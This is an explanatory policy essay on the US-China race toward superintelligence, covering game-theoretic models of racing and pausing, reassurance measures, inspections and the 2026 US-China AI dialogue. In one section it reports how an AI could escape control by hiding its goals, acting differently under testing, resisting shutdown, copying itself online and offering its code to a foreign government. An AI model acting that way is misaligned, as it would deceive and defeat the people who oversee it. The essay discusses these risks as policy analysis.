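With an escrow, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked a rival. Money has a weakness as a deposit, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to capture the chips at the same time, but that would make the attack harder. It is much less clear how many chips would be enough. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI would not make them more abundant.

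An active shield is a weapon that physically can't start a war. It might fire only after sensors detected an enemy attack, or switch itself off if it crossed into the rival's airspace. The rival would need to know that most of the American arsenal worked this way and that no unrestricted replacements existed. Each side would also have a reason to learn how to fool the sensors. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A location limit is more promising because it depends only on the weapon's own position.

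Under automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger damage to the United States' own assets, such as a power cut to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a slightly similar feature. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty on military computers could leave a country defenceless after a false alarm. A way to cancel the penalty would reduce that danger, but an aggressive leader could also use it.

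### How much reassurance does a rival need?

A rival would be hardest to reassure if it felt certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest accept that their near-term measures probably wouldn't reassure such a rival completely. But real governments are likely to be less certain, which makes them easier to reassure.

In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 30% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. If the rival is sure the leader will gain the advantage, the leader has to convince it that the chance of using it is no more than 30%. If the rival sees only a 50% chance that the leader will gain the advantage, it holds back as long as it thinks the leader would be no more than 60% likely to use it. If the rival sees only a 25% chance, it needs no reassurance, because it would hold back even if it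 were sure the leader would use the advantage.

The leader's restraint also has to last only until its rivals catch up. A rival that expects to catch up in three years needs a three-year guarantee, and a large deposit of chips might last that long even if a constitutional rule didn't.

A sudden takeoff would remove much of this help. The rival's doubts about American capabilities might disappear within weeks, while the best guarantees would take far longer to prepare. Hardware that could limit what AI systems can do, for example, might take several years to develop. The leader would therefore have to start building guarantees while its rival was still fairly relaxed, when political pressure to do so would be lowest.

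Hendrycks and Khoja think trying to reassure rivals is hopeless, because states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They write that Russia would take no comfort if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. They prefer deterrence through the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this argument ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

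Hendrycks and Khoja are right that bare assurances prove little, and Patell and Guest agree. But a rival only needs to think that waiting is less dangerous than war, which requires much less than complete trust when war could mean nuclear retaliation. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want would also make many forms of restraint easier to verify.

Their argument about accidents is stronger. They expect a project that lets AI design its own successors to alarm even allies, because its developers might lose control of the result. A promise not to use superintelligence against anyone would do little to reassure a government that expects the leader to lose control of it.

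As a more modest start, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress. He doesn't think the two countries trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. He also proposes that the United States show restraint with each new AI capability. That would give rivals some evidence of its intentions, although an aggressive leader might also pass up small advantages while waiting for a decisive one.

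The ability to make credible commitments may also create a problem for the leader, because once rivals know it has this ability, they can press it to make more of them. Patell and Guest think respect for sovereignty is a reasonable demand, but other demands might not be.

### Can the leader buy trust with shared benefits?

The leader could also make peace more attractive by sharing access to its AI or what the AI produces, such as new medicines or cheap energy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that such offers could persuade states behind the frontier to join an agreement. The offers may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

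In the signalling game, sharing gives the rival some benefit $s$, instead of 0, if the leader holds back. A rival that puts the chance of aggression at 40% would attack without this benefit, but a benefit of about 1.7 is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The benefit has to be 7.5 at 60%, and 25 at 80%, which is two and a half times everything the rival stands to lose. Sharing can therefore reassure a moderately worried government, but the leader would have to give up a great deal to reassure a frightened one.

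These figures also hold only if the rival believes the benefits will arrive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that binding commitments to share are probably technically infeasible, which leaves non-binding promises. Benefits delivered immediately are easier to believe in, but the rival could accept them and attack anyway. If the benefits include advanced AI, they also help the rival catch up. That might reassure the rival more than any promise, but a leader that wanted to stay ahead would be reluctant to allow it.

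Safety research is easier to share, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail. They would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that a leader may even share technology unilaterally when this serves its own interests. For example, it might share a method that reliably stops AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing it doesn't reveal commercial or military secrets.

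## Can states agree on limits before anyone pulls ahead?

Two states have more reason to bargain while they are close and either might lose than after one has won and needs little from the other. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth 0, and an agreement that stops both is worth 6. If each has an even chance of winning, a race is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the agreement. If one state's chance rises to 80%, a race is worth 8 to that state, so it refuses the agreement. A race is then worth only 2 to the other state, which would accept much worse terms but has less to offer. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem because the United States already had the bomb when it proposed limits.

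The state that is confident of winning might still sign the agreement if a race could also ruin the winner. If there is a 30% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with a payoff of 0, that state's expected payoff from racing is only 5.6, which is less than the agreement offers.

### Why the winner might regret the race

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence commonly believe that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that anyone who holds both beliefs should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. The paper doesn't defend either belief.

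The first danger is war, because a rival that understands what it is about to lose has a strong reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three exceptions. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States doesn't need to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely if it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Spying would either prevent the leader from gaining a lasting lead or, if it failed, give the rival more reason to attack.

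The leader could also lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its makers if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, since slow progress would let rivals catch up or intervene. Rapid progress leaves developers little time to check that their methods of control still work.

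Finally, the few people who control such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army. This is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to win in order to protect democracy.

The argument has little force for someone who expects AI to bring gradual gains that spread between countries, but that person also has little reason to race to superintelligence. A more serious gap is that Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. A government that thinks the risk is tiny could accept most of their reasoning and still want to race, provided it could deter an attack.

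### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. Their payoffs for a trust dilemma are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
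| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 12 |
| **US races** | US 12, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 12 instead of 10 by racing if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1. In the trust dilemma, the United States gets only 2 instead of 10 by racing if China holds back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

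If the United States thinks there is a probability $q$ that China will hold back, it does better in the trust dilemma by holding back too when

$$10q > 2q + (1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{9}$$

So the United States needs to be only about 11% sure that China will also hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections don't have to be perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, the United States would have to be 50% sure. If racing alone were worth 2 but being left behind were worth −10, it would have to be 58% sure.

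The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think the state would gain little, because it would still risk war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. A government confident in its engineers might put the value of racing alone above 10, and no amount of trust would be enough to make it agree to limits.

A government can also race while knowing that racing is dangerous. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. If an agreement with inspections cut the risk of China building one to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

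### When does pausing pay?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be for a self-interested state to pause. The model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can either race, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and if it does, its AI will be safe. A state that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control.

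A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins with a safe AI, is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. An escape is worth $-C$ to each state. If $W = 1$, a safe loss is worth 0. If $C$ is also 1, an escape is as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

The remaining variables are the capability gap $\Delta$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

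$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by $e^B$, where $B = 0.15/\sigma$. Let $p$ be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the other state pauses, it pays to pause too when

$$C > \frac{W}{0.15}(1-e^{-B})(1-p) - 1$$

If the other state races, it pays to pause when

$$C > \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}(e^{B}-1)(1-p) - 1$$

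Suppose the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and both $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are 0.2. Racing alone then roughly doubles a state's odds.

| | Chance of winning if both make the same choice | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | 73% | Always | If $C$ is above 0.70 |
| Laggard | 27% | If $C$ is above 1.57 | If $C$ is above 3.63 |

The frontrunner will probably win even if it doesn't race. Racing against a paused laggard would raise its chance of winning from 73% to 85%, which isn't worth a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. Racing against a paused frontrunner would raise the laggard's chance from 27% to 44%. If $C = 1$, racing is worth about 0.31 to the laggard and pausing is worth 0.27, so it races.

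In this example, both states race if $C$ is below 0.70. Between 0.70 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Above 1.57, both pause. If the two states were exactly level, they would also face the trust dilemma when $C$ was between about 0.8 and 2.2, where each would pause only if the other did.

The laggard is harder to persuade, and its threshold of 1.57 depends on the assumptions. If the loser still got some of the benefits, so that $W = 0.7$, the threshold would fall to 0.80. If $\sigma$ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 3.56, because a paused laggard would be less likely to win by luck.

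The model also assumes that a state can go faster only by being less safe. But a government might believe it could gain the same speed with only a 2% risk of losing control, in which case the laggard would pause only if $C$ were above about 18. A sincere disagreement about how hard AI is to control could therefore matter more than anything diplomats can change.

The confident leader in this section's opening example refused limits because the agreement would have taken the prize away. The frontrunner in this model, however, pauses readily because it is still likely to win after a pause. A leader might therefore accept a slower, safer race long before it would accept a ban. The laggard has more reason to want a ban, because a pause leaves it likely to lose.

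Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. These show that concern has spread, but most of the evidence comes from American polls and from Western governments that have since left office, so it is weak evidence of how the current American and Chinese leaders would weigh the risk.

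### The AI could be the winner

Rendall and colleagues also identify three risks of a race, but their list is slightly different. A state could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or both sides could lose control of the AI. In the last case, they write, the AI might end up at the top of the new hierarchy, where the winning state had hoped to be.

The risk of losing control of its AI limits the advantage any state can expect from being first. A government that is 90% sure of winning, and 80% sure of controlling its AI if it wins, has only a 72% chance of getting the power it wants. Much of the argument about whether a leader could disarm its rivals assumes that the AI would carry out the leader's orders.

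Rendall and colleagues explain why a superintelligence might not obey its developers. Developers reward an AI for doing what they want, but they mostly don't know why it complies, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Almost any goal would give a superintelligence a reason to avoid being switched off. It could spread copies of itself online or persuade people to protect it. It could also send its code to a foreign government that had little to lose and offer to help that government dominate the world.

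None of this is certain. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though it needn't be superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that year that it was hard to be extremely confident either way.

A race would probably make loss of control more likely. Developers would have less time for safety research, governments would keep more of the work secret, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together. Whether humans keep control of AI could then depend on the least cautious project.

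### The case for racing anyway

Aschenbrenner accepts that a superintelligence might be hard to control, and he sees this as another reason to race, because a state with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. If it were six months ahead, for example, it could pause for three and still be in front. It could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a strong position.

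Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not attacking first, and on the United States being able either to intimidate China into accepting its terms or to disarm it without unacceptable harm. American leaders would also have to want to give up some of their lead to work on safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The plan makes most sense if the lead is large and both sides know it, because a country with a small or disputed lead can't give up much of it without risking defeat.

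Other supporters of racing don't trust China. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a weaker argument against an agreement that would also bind Alibaba, provided inspectors could check its compliance.

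The possibility of cheating is the best argument against an agreement. A state that secretly broke the rules might gain an irreversible advantage, leaving the honest side no chance to correct its mistake. Katzke and Futerman answer that neither side would want to cheat, because both would fear the race that followed. That argument holds only if a state that cheats expects to be caught before its advantage becomes irreversible.

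### What would inspectors have to find?

Inspectors would have to look for secret data centres and for forbidden work in the ones they knew about. They might also have to find research on better algorithms, which needs far fewer chips, and stolen copies of powerful models.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, suggests that intelligence agencies could watch construction and energy use. Independent auditors could check what the chips were doing, and controls built into the chips could help enforce the rules. The longer paper also suggests using whistleblowers.

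Such monitoring might reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly for this reason. An inspection has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to rule out arms control for AI in general, because the same systems serve armies and civilians. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, which would need unusually large projects and isn't yet part of any country's economy. States could also keep the data centres they open to inspectors separate from those that run military AI.

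An intelligence explosion driven by software could be hard to monitor, because it might not need a special site and satellites can't show what the chips in an ordinary data centre are doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

Better algorithms would also gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 1,000 in five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on chips could therefore give states extra years, but they would have to keep tightening it or restrict research as well.

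A fast takeoff makes late detection much more dangerous. Suppose a state breaks the agreement and its AI improves as in the earlier example, with doublings that take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months. If the other side needs four months to detect the breach and three to restart its own project, the cheating state's AI will be eight times as capable by then. With steady four-month doublings, it would be only 3.4 times as capable. If inspectors found the breach after one month instead of four, the AI would have doubled only once in either case. Inspectors therefore have to work fastest at the start of a breach, when there is the least evidence of it.

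The honest side could respond faster by keeping a project ready to restart, but its rival might mistake this for preparation to cheat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by researchers at MIRI, proposes building an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI and stop it everywhere. MIRI wants states to use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades, but argues that they should build it even if they haven't decided to halt. Building it may be easier to agree on than a halt, since no state has to give up a lead when it signs. The Off Switch would take years to build, so states would need to start before they are frightened.

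### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little cooperation followed until Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

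The US and Chinese leaders went further in Washington in September, agreeing to hold talks in November on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House's text gave no date for the channel to open, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

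In the same month some AI companies called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in August for actions that would speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Trump, who has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", played down the calls for a slowdown.

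The dialogue had started by 11 November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said the incident channel would let each warn the other promptly. He had earlier suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

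Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but there is no sign of a way to verify compliance. It also restricts how armies use AI but not how capable the AI can become.

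On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China gives up little by taking this position, since a country that is behind gains more from limits on the country ahead. Days earlier, Washington had moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

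Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both states are confident of winning, there may be no deal that satisfies both, as with two states that each expect to win a war. If the United States put its chance of winning at 80% and China put its own at 65%, both would refuse the agreement in this section's opening example.

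The incident channel could still help prevent an accidental war. Experts told VOA that it might cover an AI agent that broke into foreign computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would include unexpected behaviour during AI research, which comes closest to covering the start of a takeoff. But a company whose AI suddenly began to improve much faster might consider that a success rather than an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share.
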